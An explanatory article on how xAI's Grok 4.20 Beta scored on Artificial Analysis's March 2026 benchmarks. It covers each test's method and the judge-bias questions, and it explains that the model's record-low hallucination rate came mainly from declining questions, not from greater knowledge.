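# How Grok 4.20 Beta scored on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks

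## What was tested in March 2026, and by whom?

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models and publishes the scores, tested Grok 4.20 Beta, a large language model that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had released to software developers that month. The model scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests on a scale of 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shared first place with 57, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Grok 4, xAI's flagship of July 2025, scored 42. When Grok 4.20 could not answer a factual question correctly, it made up an answer less often than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested.

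The 48 is a score for reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. xAI sold the same release in two other forms, one of which scored far lower.

### From public beta to API

Grok 4.20 was made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI on February 2, 2026 (Gerut, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). Musk hoped to use the deal to build data centers in space (Tamsut, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the AI business SpaceXAI in July, and the company's own developer documentation called it SpaceXSI in November.

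xAI brought the model out in stages. A public beta came in February and a second version, Beta 2, in early March. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Launched by Elon Musk's xAI*, which relied on the Grok account on X, credited Beta 2 with fewer false answers, cleaner display of scientific notation and better judgment about when to search for images. The changes to display and image search would hardly show up in tests that are mostly text. The claim about false answers was xAI's description of its own product, and the March tests put an outside number on it.

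Developers then got access to the model through xAI's API, the paid interface through which programs call a model. In SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, a log of changes to the developer products, the announcement of Grok 4.20 and its multi-agent version is dated March 10. The log has no entry for either of the earlier betas. Other companies that offer or list the model give slightly different dates. Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to AI models, lists March 9 for the multi-agent version, while Sim, which tracks models for people building AI agents, lists March 10 for the whole family. At least one comparison site gives March 12.

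Artificial Analysis listed the model as "Grok 4.20 Beta 0309". The digits match March 9, the build date given by Build Fast with AI, a vendor's blog. The label matters because xAI kept revising Grok 4.20 without changing the main version number. Artificial Analysis' page *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* gives figures for the April 7 revision, not the March build.

### Three variants, two of them scored

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and companies charge by the token. The reasoning variant of Grok 4.20 uses some of its tokens to work through a problem before answering, while the non-reasoning variant answers directly.

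The non-reasoning variant scored much lower. Build Fast with AI gives it 30 on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 21 for non-reasoning models at similar prices. Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results from elsewhere, lists 29.7 and credits Artificial Analysis. Reasoning therefore raised Grok 4.20's score by 18 or 19 points, about twice the gap between the reasoning variant and the two leading models. A developer who chose the non-reasoning variant for speed was using a much weaker model than the headline score suggests, though a good one for its class.

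The multi-agent variant sends each request to a team of 4 or 16 copies of the model, called agents, which search, analyze and discuss the question in parallel. A leader agent then writes the answer. SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*, the developer guide to this variant, recommends 4 agents for focused questions and 16 for deep research. The customer sees only the leader's answer and tool calls by default but pays for every token the agents use.

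Cloudflare, a network company that relays requests to the model, gives an example of the overhead on its page *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*. A user asked in seven words what the three laws of thermodynamics are. The request used 11,014 input tokens, nearly all of them text the user hadn't typed, and 3,159 output tokens, of which 2,704 were reasoning.

Some websites imply that Artificial Analysis scored this variant too. Design for Online's *xAI* (2026), a page about the multi-agent beta, lists an Intelligence Index of 48.5 and names Artificial Analysis as the source. A reader could conclude that a team of agents did no better than a single one, but no one had measured this.

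Artificial Analysis almost certainly had not tested the multi-agent variant. Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* (2026) lists the same 48.5 for the ordinary reasoning variant. The two pages also share a coding score of 42.2 and identical results, to the decimal, on all seven individual tests that both show. The non-reasoning variant differs from them on every one of these figures. Repeated runs of even a single model vary a little, so two separately tested systems would not match on all nine figures. The site evidently copied the reasoning model's results onto the multi-agent page.

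gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta*, a secondhand blog account of the March results, also reports that Artificial Analysis tested the reasoning and non-reasoning variants and left out the third. Artificial Analysis's own page on the April revision also lists only those two variants.

Artificial Analysis would also have had to change its procedure to get a full score for the multi-agent variant, because several tests in the index require a model to use tools that the tester supplies, such as a command line. According to SpaceXSI's guide, the variant does not accept customer-supplied tools of this kind. Cloudflare advertises "function calling", the usual way of supplying such tools, but SpaceXSI makes the model and is the better authority on what it accepts. The 48.5 is best read as a more precise version of the published 48 for the reasoning variant, which leaves the multi-agent variant with no known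 score.

### How Artificial Analysis tests models

Artificial Analysis began as a side project. In 2023 Micah Hill-Smith was building an AI assistant for legal research and kept having to work out which model was good enough for each step, at what speed and cost. He couldn't find anyone who measured these independently across all the models, so he and George Cameron launched a website with their own measurements in January 2024. They had just over 20 staff when they told this story in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview from January 2026. Artificial Analysis says it has now benchmarked more than 500 models.

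The founders run every test themselves mainly because AI companies can make their own models look better without lying. Hill-Smith gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. To report a higher score than GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Google gave its model 32 worked examples in each topic. A rival's model tested without those examples would look worse for reasons unrelated to its ability.

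Artificial Analysis instead sends every model the same prompts, in English and without worked examples, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In March 2026 it was using version 4.0 of the index, which dated from January. The ten tests in this version range from office work and customer support to coding, physics research and factual recall. Version 4.0 replaced three older tests because the best models had nearly mastered them, and this change lowered the top score from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported at the time. A score of 48 on this version therefore doesn't mean that a model failed half of what ordinary users ask of it.

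The testers use the models through the API, not through consumer apps. In an app, the company decides which instructions and tools accompany the model. Through xAI's API, built-in tools such as web search stay off until the developer turns them on. The score of 48 applies to the API model, and a person chatting with Grok in its app or on X in March 2026 may have had a better or worse experience for reasons the index could not measure.

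Chance also affects the scores, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Hill-Smith said that the company repeats its tests often enough to place the index within about one point either way, at 95% confidence. If so, chance doesn't explain the 6 points Grok 4.20 gained over Grok 4 or the 9 by which it trailed the leaders, but a one-point difference between two models means very little. The margin accounts only for random variation, not for whether the ten tests were the right ones to choose.

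### How independent is it?

Artificial Analysis makes its public rankings free to read, and Hill-Smith told Latent Space that "no one pays to be on the website." The company earns money by selling large companies subscriptions to its reports, which cover questions such as whether to rent a model or run one on leased chips. It also sells private benchmarking, including to companies that build AI.

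That rule removes the most blatant conflict of interest, but a company can still be a customer of Artificial Analysis while its products appear in the public rankings. AI developers can also use good scores, and Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the organizations that cite it publicly.

A second problem can arise when developers give Artificial Analysis early access to a model through a private connection, as some do so that scores are ready on release day. A developer could in principle put a stronger model behind that connection than the one it later sells. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis has what it calls a mystery shopper policy. Its staff register accounts that do not carry the company's name and rerun the ability and speed tests, so the developer cannot tell who is running them. Hill-Smith said that developers know about the policy and have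 never objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat. The check suits a model like Grok 4.20, whose API was open to paying developers from about March 10. It would detect a substituted model, but not whether the makers had tuned the model to do well on these particular tests.

Hill-Smith regarded such tuning as the biggest difficulty. Once everyone watches a test, researchers work on whatever it measures, and scores can rise faster than general ability. He gave the example of competition mathematics, where models had become exceptional, but this had only partly helped with the coding and other work people want from them. His one remedy was to keep building new tests, which is also why the index changes so often.

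Artificial Analysis names eight investors. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross funded it through AI Grant, their program for start-ups. Andrew Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, which disclosed his stake in its article on the new index. In 2018, Adam D'Angelo joined the board of OpenAI, whose model tied for first place. Guillermo Rauch runs Vercel, which resells Grok 4.20 and competing models. The others are Charlie Songhurst, Shawn Wang (known as swyx), and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

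Wang was also the interviewer on Latent Space, so the fullest account of the safeguards comes from the two founders talking to an investor in their company. He did ask awkward questions, including how he could pay them and whether the labs gave them discounts. The answer on discounts was "there is a mix", and the conversation moved on to private connections before anyone explained which labs pay for what.

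None of this is evidence that anyone biased the March results. Several of the ten tests are public, so anyone with an API account and some money can rerun them. The hallucination test, on which Grok 4.20 set its record, is much harder for outsiders to check. Artificial Analysis wrote that test itself and has published only a tenth of the questions, to keep the rest out of companies' training data. This protects the test from cheating, but it also means that readers have to trust Artificial Analysis more for the record than for the other scores.

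## How did it do on work tasks, coding, science and following instructions?

Grok 4.20 Beta did best on tests of whether it kept to precise rules. It came first at following instructions and second at simulated customer support. On office work, it scored far below GPT-5.4 and about the same as Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model from November 2025. It also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 13 to 14 points on both coding tests.

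These results come from nine of the ten tests in the index, leaving out AA-Omniscience, the hallucination test. Most of the scores below for Grok 4.20 with reasoning come from LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)*, a web page that repeats Artificial Analysis data. The test descriptions come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which now covers version 5 of the index but still includes details of retired tests and a history of changes. A score is the share of tasks that a model got right, usually averaged over several runs, except on GDPval-AA, which uses ratings.

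### Office work: GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA tests how well a model does professional work that ends in a finished document, set of slides, diagram or spreadsheet. OpenAI wrote the original 1,320 tasks with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, which cover 44 occupations in nine industries.

Each run takes place in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds any files the task refers to. The harness, a program called Stirrup that Artificial Analysis wrote and published, lets the model run commands there, search the web and read web pages. The model works in turns and must call a tool to submit its files at the end. If it never calls that tool, it fails the task, even if the files in the sandbox are good.

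Work like this has no answer key, so another AI model judges it. The judge gets the task, the reference files and submissions from two different models, randomly labeled A and B. It picks the submission that better answers the task, or calls a tie. Artificial Analysis then converts the results of many comparisons into ratings using Elo, a system best known from chess.

Elo ratings predict how often one model will beat another. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has the rating R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win is

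1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a tie counts as half a win. Only the difference between the two ratings matters. Models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

At release, Grok 4.20 had a rating of 1062, according to gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 1316, or 254 points more. For that gap, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(254/400)), or about 0.19. The judge should therefore have preferred Grok's files to Gemini's about 19 times in 100.

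Gemini itself was far from the best at this test. In a copy of the leaderboard archived on April 29, 2026, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.4 at 1674, Gemini at 1314 and Grok 4.20 at 1045. At those ratings, Grok would win about one in 38 comparisons against GPT-5.4. Grok had lost 17 points since its release, but this means little because its rating had a margin of error of more than 20 points either way, and ratings can shift as new models join the comparisons.

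Grok 4 had a rating of 982, so Grok 4.20 should beat it 59% of the time. That gain is larger than the margins of error, but it is small for eight months of development, and Grok 4.1 Fast had already reached 1042. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than a year old, had 1050. GPT-5.4 scored 1342 even with reasoning switched off, so a lack of reasoning time doesn't explain why Grok was behind.

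Ratings on the same leaderboard also depend a lot on the software around a model. The leaderboard includes a few consumer chatbots, which did the tasks with their own tools instead of Stirrup. xAI's paid chatbot SuperGrok, running Grok 4, was rated 882, which is 100 points below Grok 4 in Stirrup. Google's chatbot with Gemini 3 Pro was more than 200 points below the same model in Stirrup. Since Grok 4 did better in Stirrup than in xAI's own product, a low score for Grok 4.20 can't be blamed on Stirrup simply because it differs from that product.

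Grok's rating of 1062 in March put it slightly above GPT-5.1 without reasoning. That model was at exactly 1000 on the archived leaderboard, with no margin of error, which suggests that it was the fixed point of the scale. The March rating did not compare Grok with human experts, although 1000 stood for their performance from June to September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that xAI's April 2026 revision raised the rating to 1179.

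### The judge was a Google model

In March, a single Google model judged all the GDPval-AA comparisons. Artificial Analysis first used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when Google retired the older model. Artificial Analysis's changelog doesn't give the date of the switch. From then on, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded its own files against those of competing models.

A model used as a judge may favor work that resembles its own. Hiding the names does not rule this out, because the judge could prefer a familiar writing style or layout without recognizing who produced the document. Such a preference would have hurt Grok mainly in its comparisons with Gemini models.

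The ratings suggest that any effect of bias toward Google was limited. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked 47th on the leaderboard, 360 points behind GPT-5.4 and also behind models from Anthropic, MiniMax and Xiaomi. A judge with a strong bias toward Google is unlikely to have produced that order. Such bias also can't explain why Grok was so far behind GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. It may explain some of the 254-point gap between Grok and Gemini. To find out how much, someone would have to give the same pairs of files to a different judge.

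In June 2026, Artificial Analysis began sending each comparison to one of three judges, currently models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This reduces any favoritism but doesn't eliminate it. xAI is still at a slight disadvantage because its three main American competitors each have a model on the panel and it has none.

Artificial Analysis uses a Grok model as one of three judges on a separate test of legal work. It checked whether the judges favored models from their own companies and found "minimal bias". This is mildly reassuring about the March results, but the judges in the legal test are newer models, and they grade each piece of work against a checklist, which leaves less room for preference than choosing between two submissions.

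### Customer support: τ²-Bench Telecom

τ²-Bench Telecom (pronounced "tau-squared") comes from Sierra, a company that makes AI agents for customer service. The tested model plays a support agent for a phone company, and a second AI model plays the customer. The customer may have lost service, mobile data or the ability to send picture messages. Both sides can act, so the agent has to use its own tools and also talk the customer through steps on the phone.

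The agent succeeds if the problem is fixed by the end. For example, the test may check whether the customer's mobile data works. The agent's politeness and efficiency don't affect the score. Artificial Analysis ran 114 tasks three times each and allowed up to 100 steps per attempt. In March it used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, to play the customer in every run, so that no tested model got an easier customer than another.

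Grok 4.20 scored 96.5%, or 330 successes in 342 attempts. Only GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z AI, scored higher, with 98.2%, a difference of six attempts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored lower than Grok. With reasoning switched off, Grok's score fell to 69.6%, according to Design for Online.

Grok 4.20 Beta solved nearly every support case but lost four out of five comparisons with Gemini on office work, partly because the two tests are scored differently. In the phone test, any solution that gets the phone working counts equally, even a clumsy one. GDPval-AA compares models' work, so a usable spreadsheet loses if the other model's is better. Elo ratings are relative, so some models would have low ratings even if all of them did competent work.

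The tasks are also very different. A phone fault has a limited number of causes, and the agent has a fixed set of tools for finding them. The 114 cases are a sample from 2,285 that Sierra generated with a program, so many of them are similar. This makes the skill easier to learn, and a developer could train a model on similar cases without using the test cases themselves. There is no evidence that xAI did so. In an office task, the model has to work out what a good result would look like and then produce it, and what suits a lawyer may not suit an accountant.

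By March the best models were failing so few cases on the phone test that it no longer showed which was better. In June Artificial Analysis replaced it with τ³-Banking, in which the agent has to find the right policy among about 700 documents before it changes a customer's account.

### Coding: Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode

Terminal-Bench Hard tests whether a model can complete computer tasks by typing commands. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed it with open-source programmers. The tasks include installing Windows XP, modernizing a program written in COBOL, recovering a password and playing the text adventure Zork. Artificial Analysis used 44 tasks and ran each one three times.

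In each round, the model reviews the state of the machine and plans its next commands. In March it had up to 100 rounds and two hours per task, and could read at most a million tokens in total. Automatic tests then check the result, and the model has to pass all of them, so a solution that is 90% complete scores zero.

Grok 4.20 scored 40.9%, or 54 successes in 132 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 54%, a lead equal to roughly six of the 44 tasks. The difference is clear, but with so few tasks, a different selection could have made it noticeably larger or smaller. Without reasoning, Grok scored 22%.

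SciCode tests scientific programming. It breaks 80 laboratory problems from 16 disciplines into 288 steps, and the model writes a Python function for each. The prompt includes background notes by scientists, so a model that doesn't know the relevant physics or chemistry may still solve the problem. It also includes the code for earlier steps, because later functions build on it. The benchmark then runs the model's code to check whether it gives the right results.

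Grok 4.20 scored 44.7% on SciCode, against 59% for Gemini. At the time, the grader stopped any program after 60 seconds. Artificial Analysis raised this limit to 300 seconds in September 2026 because some correct programs had failed only for being slow, so the March scores may be somewhat too low. The old limit could explain Grok's deficit only if Grok's correct programs were much slower than Gemini's, and there is no evidence that they were.

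In SciCode, the model writes one function at a time and can't test its code first. In Terminal-Bench Hard, it can run commands, see what went wrong and try again. Grok was behind by a similar margin on both, which suggests a general weakness in coding rather than just trouble with long tasks or unfamiliar tools.

### Long documents: AA-LCR

AA-LCR (Long Context Reasoning) tests how well a model finds and combines information in long documents. Artificial Analysis wrote the 100 questions, each of which comes with about 100,000 tokens of text, such as company reports, government consultations, legal documents or academic papers. The questions require reasoning across several documents, so a keyword search is rarely enough.

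Grok 4.20 scored 59.0%, getting about two in five questions wrong even though all the documents fit easily in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The window holds 2 million tokens, about twenty times the length of the material for one question. A large context window lets a model accept more text but doesn't guarantee that it uses the text well.

Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected the official answers to 16 of the 100 questions and clarified the grading instructions. It had graded all the models tested in March with the same faulty answer key, so the errors affected comparisons between models less than the scores themselves. Still, a difference of a few points on this version of the test is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

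Reasoning mode mattered more here than on any other test with percentage scores for both variants. Without it, Grok's score dropped from 59.0% to 18%. The drop was only 7.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the two tests of academic questions. This makes sense if intermediate steps mainly help a model keep track of information in front of it. They can do less when the model lacks the knowledge a question requires.

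### Following instructions: IFBench

IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. The instructions cover tasks such as counting, formatting and rearranging sentences, so a program can check whether an answer complies. The Allen Institute for AI, which made the test, chose 58 kinds of instruction unlike those models are usually trained on. Artificial Analysis ran each model on 294 prompts five times.

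The checker is slightly lenient. It passes an answer that breaks a rule only because of a friendly opening line, a closing remark or some asterisks. An answer can therefore pass and still need cleaning up before another program can use it.

Grok 4.20 took first place with 82.9%. That was 29.2 points higher than Grok 4, according to an Artificial Analysis post quoted by Elizabeta Kuzevska, who builds AI systems for businesses, which implies that Grok 4 scored 53.7%. The gain was by far the biggest among the tests for which both models' results are known.

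Grok 4.20 improved only with reasoning mode on. Without reasoning, it scored 47.8%, worse than Grok 4. A model that reasons first can draft an answer, count the words and fix mistakes before the user sees anything.

IFBench also checks only the form of an answer, so a factually wrong answer passes if it has the required number of sentences. Following such instructions is useful when another program has to read the model's output, for instance when the model fills in a form, but it is a small part of most office work. Grok's success here is therefore compatible with its poor rating on GDPval-AA, where the judge assesses the quality of the whole piece of work.

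Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the index and replaced the phone test in June 2026. These were the two tests on which Grok 4.20 had done best compared with its competitors.

### Science: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that both of the experts consulted answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which also describes the company's other tests, reports that experts with a PhD score 65% on GPQA, while skilled non-experts score 34% even when they can search the web.

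Grok 4.20 scored 88.5% on the science test. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4, according to glia.ca, a website that lists benchmark results. Google and OpenAI may have used different prompts or settings, so the gaps of 4 to 6 points, or 8 to 12 questions, are only approximate. All three models scored so close to the top that the test was of little use for telling which one knew more science.

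Humanity's Last Exam is much harder. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from experts in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Artificial Analysis used the 2,158 questions that don't involve images and gave the models no tools. In March, the grader was OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which compared each answer with the official one. Favoritism is less of a worry here than in GDPval-AA because the grader only decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

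The exam uses questions chosen partly by testing them on leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made it unfairly hard for those models, and Artificial Analysis advises against comparing their scores on it with those of other models. The warning doesn't apply to Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or GPT-5.4, none of which existed then.

Grok 4.20 answered 30.0% of the questions correctly. As a rough comparison, glia.ca lists 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That figure comes from Scale AI's own leaderboard, so part of the difference may come from how the exam was run. Grok was still probably behind Google's older model as well as its newer one.

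CritPt is the benchmark closest to what scientists do. More than 60 researchers, led by groups at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, contributed unpublished physics problems, so a model can't have seen the solutions during training. Each answer is a number, a formula or Python code, which leaves almost no room for lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis tested each model on 70 problems, five times each, and sent the answers to the CritPt authors' server for grading.

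Neither gu-log's account of the March results nor LLMBase's list of Grok 4.20 scores includes a figure for CritPt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a joint leader of the index, scored 18%. By late 2026 the highest score on the same set of problems was 35.7%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. A revised set, published since then, corrects errors and unclear wording.

### All the scores

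The table's scores are percentages, except those for GDPval-AA, which are Elo ratings as of April 29. An asterisk marks a figure that the model's developer reported.

| Test | Tasks | Grok 4.20, reasoning | Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 220 | 1045 (1062 at release) | 908 | GPT-5.4: 1674; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 1314; Grok 4: 982 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 114 | 96.5% | 69.6% | GLM-5: 98.2% |
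| Terminal-Bench Hard | 44 | 40.9% | 22% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 54% |
| SciCode | 288 | 44.7% | 32.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 59% |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 59.0% | 18% | – |
| IFBench | 294 | 82.9% | 47.8% | Grok 4: 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 88.5% | 78.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.3%*; GPT-5.4: 92.8%* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 30.0% | 22.5% | – |
| CritPt | 70 | – | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 18% |

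## Why did it hallucinate less than any other model tested?

Grok 4.20 Beta achieved its record-low hallucination rate mainly by declining to answer where earlier xAI models had guessed. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, it gave wrong answers to 22%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. It also answered fewer questions correctly than Grok 4, so the improvement didn't come from greater knowledge.

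### How the test works

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) built it at Artificial Analysis, choosing fields in which people depend on precise facts and which together account for 44% of US wages.

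An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It then rewrote or threw out any that were ambiguous, too easy or tied to the wording of one source. For example, many cases fit an early question about a contract law case on "remoteness of damage", so the agent narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council decision. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several labs to make sure the questions were hard enough.

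The tested model gets no documents or tools, so it has to answer from memory. It is told to give only the answer or to make clear that it doesn't know, and that admitting this is better than being wrong.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorts each response into one of four classes. For example, the right answer to a question about the energy content of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than the grades from the three other models they tried.

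The grader is strict about some details. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, it marks "1.5" incorrect, so some of the "hallucinations" are nearly correct answers. It is lenient about hedging. A response of "I don't know" followed by two possible names counts as declining to answer, even if either name alone would have been marked incorrect.

OpenAI's model generated the questions and Google's graded the answers. If either was biased toward its own maker's models, a record would have been harder for Grok to set.

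### Three ways to score the same answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions the model declined. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers and gives the share of the remaining questions on which the model was wrong. The Omniscience Index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. Here is how two imaginary models would do on 100 questions:

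| | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 30 | 2 | 14 | 54 | 30% | 14/70 = 20% | 16 |
| Bold model | 40 | 2 | 48 | 10 | 40% | 48/60 = 80% | −8 |

The model that guesses more often scores better on accuracy but worse on the other two measures. Most tests of AI models report only accuracy, which counts both a wrong answer and a blank as zero. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but can't lower it, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this scoring teaches models to bluff.

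The Omniscience Index adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines to answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering changes its score by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. This is positive only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The hallucination rate has no such balance, so a model judged on it alone never gains by answering a question it could decline. Suppose the cautious model correctly answers one of the 54 questions it had declined. Its 14 wrong answers are now out of 69 questions instead of 70, which raises its hallucination rate from 20% to 20.3%. A wrong answer would have raised the rate more.

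### How solid was the record?

In a post that Kuzevska quotes, Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.20 Beta's hallucination rate at 22%, compared with 25% for the previous record holder, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder reported the same result as a non-hallucination rate of 78%.

A copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from March 4, 2026, days before the test, supports this. Haiku without reasoning had a hallucination rate of 24.7%, followed by Grok 3 mini, an older and smaller xAI model, at 25.4%. xAI had therefore made a cautious model before, though Grok 3 mini answered only 15% of the questions correctly.

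The summary at the top of the same page lists a hallucination rate of 0% for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, which would be lower than Grok's. These zeros almost certainly stand for missing data. The detailed figures include no rate for either model, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that introduced the test, reports a rate of 48% for one of them.

Chance probably doesn't explain a lead of nearly three points. Artificial Analysis asks each question only once, but it asks 6,000 questions, and the Omniscience Index barely changed when Jackson and colleagues ran a few models ten times.

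Outsiders can also make a rough check with the 600 published questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the published and secret questions of a revised version of the test. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of a fifth of a point.

### It declined more and did not know more

The announcement of the record, as Kuzevska quotes it, leaves out how many questions Grok 4.20 Beta got right. The leaderboard puts a ceiling on the number. On April 24, the third-highest Omniscience Index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 20. Grok 4.20 Beta was on the same leaderboard and outside the top three, so it scored 20 at most. If A is accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both in percent, the formulas above give

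Omniscience Index = A − H × (100 − A) / 100

If Grok 4.20 Beta's hallucination rate was 22% and its index score was no more than 20, its accuracy was about 35% at most. Grok 4 was more accurate, scoring 39% in November 2025, tied with GPT-5 for the highest in the paper, and 41% on the March leaderboard.

The April revision was more cautious still, with a hallucination rate of 17%, breaking the March version's record. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reports that the next model, Grok 4.3, gained 8 points of accuracy over the revision. Subtracting those points from Grok 4.3's score puts the revision's accuracy at about 27%.

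Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 got about 41 right and 38 wrong, and declined or partially answered 21. The April revision got about 27 right and 12 wrong, and declined or partially answered 61. It gave 14 fewer right answers and 26 fewer wrong ones.

The newer model gave fewer right answers, perhaps because it declined some questions it could have answered, or because it knew less to begin with. Larger models tend to have higher accuracy on this test, and Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. xAI has not disclosed the size of Grok 4.20, so we can't tell from the scores which reason matters more.

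A comparison with Grok 4.1 Fast separates caution from knowledge better, because that model's accuracy with reasoning was 25%, close to the April revision's. Its hallucination rate, however, was 72%. It gave about 54 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the revision gave 12. The two xAI models had similar knowledge but differed greatly in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

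### What a low rate can hide

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. The Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, which has only one billion parameters, in May 2026. It soon had the lowest rate, at 1%, and was still in first place on a September copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate because it answered very few questions correctly and declined nearly all the rest. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives its Omniscience Index as −1. By the formula above, that score and a hallucination rate of 1% mean it got at most about one question in a hundred right. Models of similar size that guessed scored between −70 and −89, and Artificial Analysis called declining "the more honest posture".

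On MiniCPM5-1B's discussion page, a user took the result to mean that the model was nearly ideal for retrieving knowledge, and wondered whether there had been a mistake. OpenBMB, the developer, replied that small models can get a low hallucination rate by refusing often, and that readers should also look at accuracy and the share of questions attempted. This explanation deserves some trust because OpenBMB was playing down its own first place, which it had chosen not to advertise.

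In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, had a non-hallucination rate of 78%, the same rate that had made headlines for Grok 4.20 Beta in March. MiniCPM5-2B attempted just 29% of the questions and got 8% right.

Jackson and colleagues had anticipated this problem. In their paper, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 on the Omniscience Index and ranked fourth among 36 models, because nearly all the real models scored below zero. They suggested halving the penalty for a wrong answer in a later version. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that refused every question would still score 0.

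### When is declining useful?

Grok's low hallucination rate was still useful. A wrong answer to a legal or medical question can do harm, and the person who asked often can't tell it's wrong. If they get "I don't know" instead, they can look elsewhere.

A model with a search tool can also look up an answer when it detects a gap in its knowledge, but it may not search if it is confident in a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious models for this kind of work, even ones with little knowledge, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

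A cautious model still needs knowledge to choose the right search terms. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP". A model should interpret this as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. If it searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, it will find nothing useful.

xAI's later models moved back toward answering. Grok 4.3 had a hallucination rate 8 points above the April revision's. Grok 4.5, which took fourth place on the Intelligence Index in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), knew far more and guessed far more. It had 52% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 54%.

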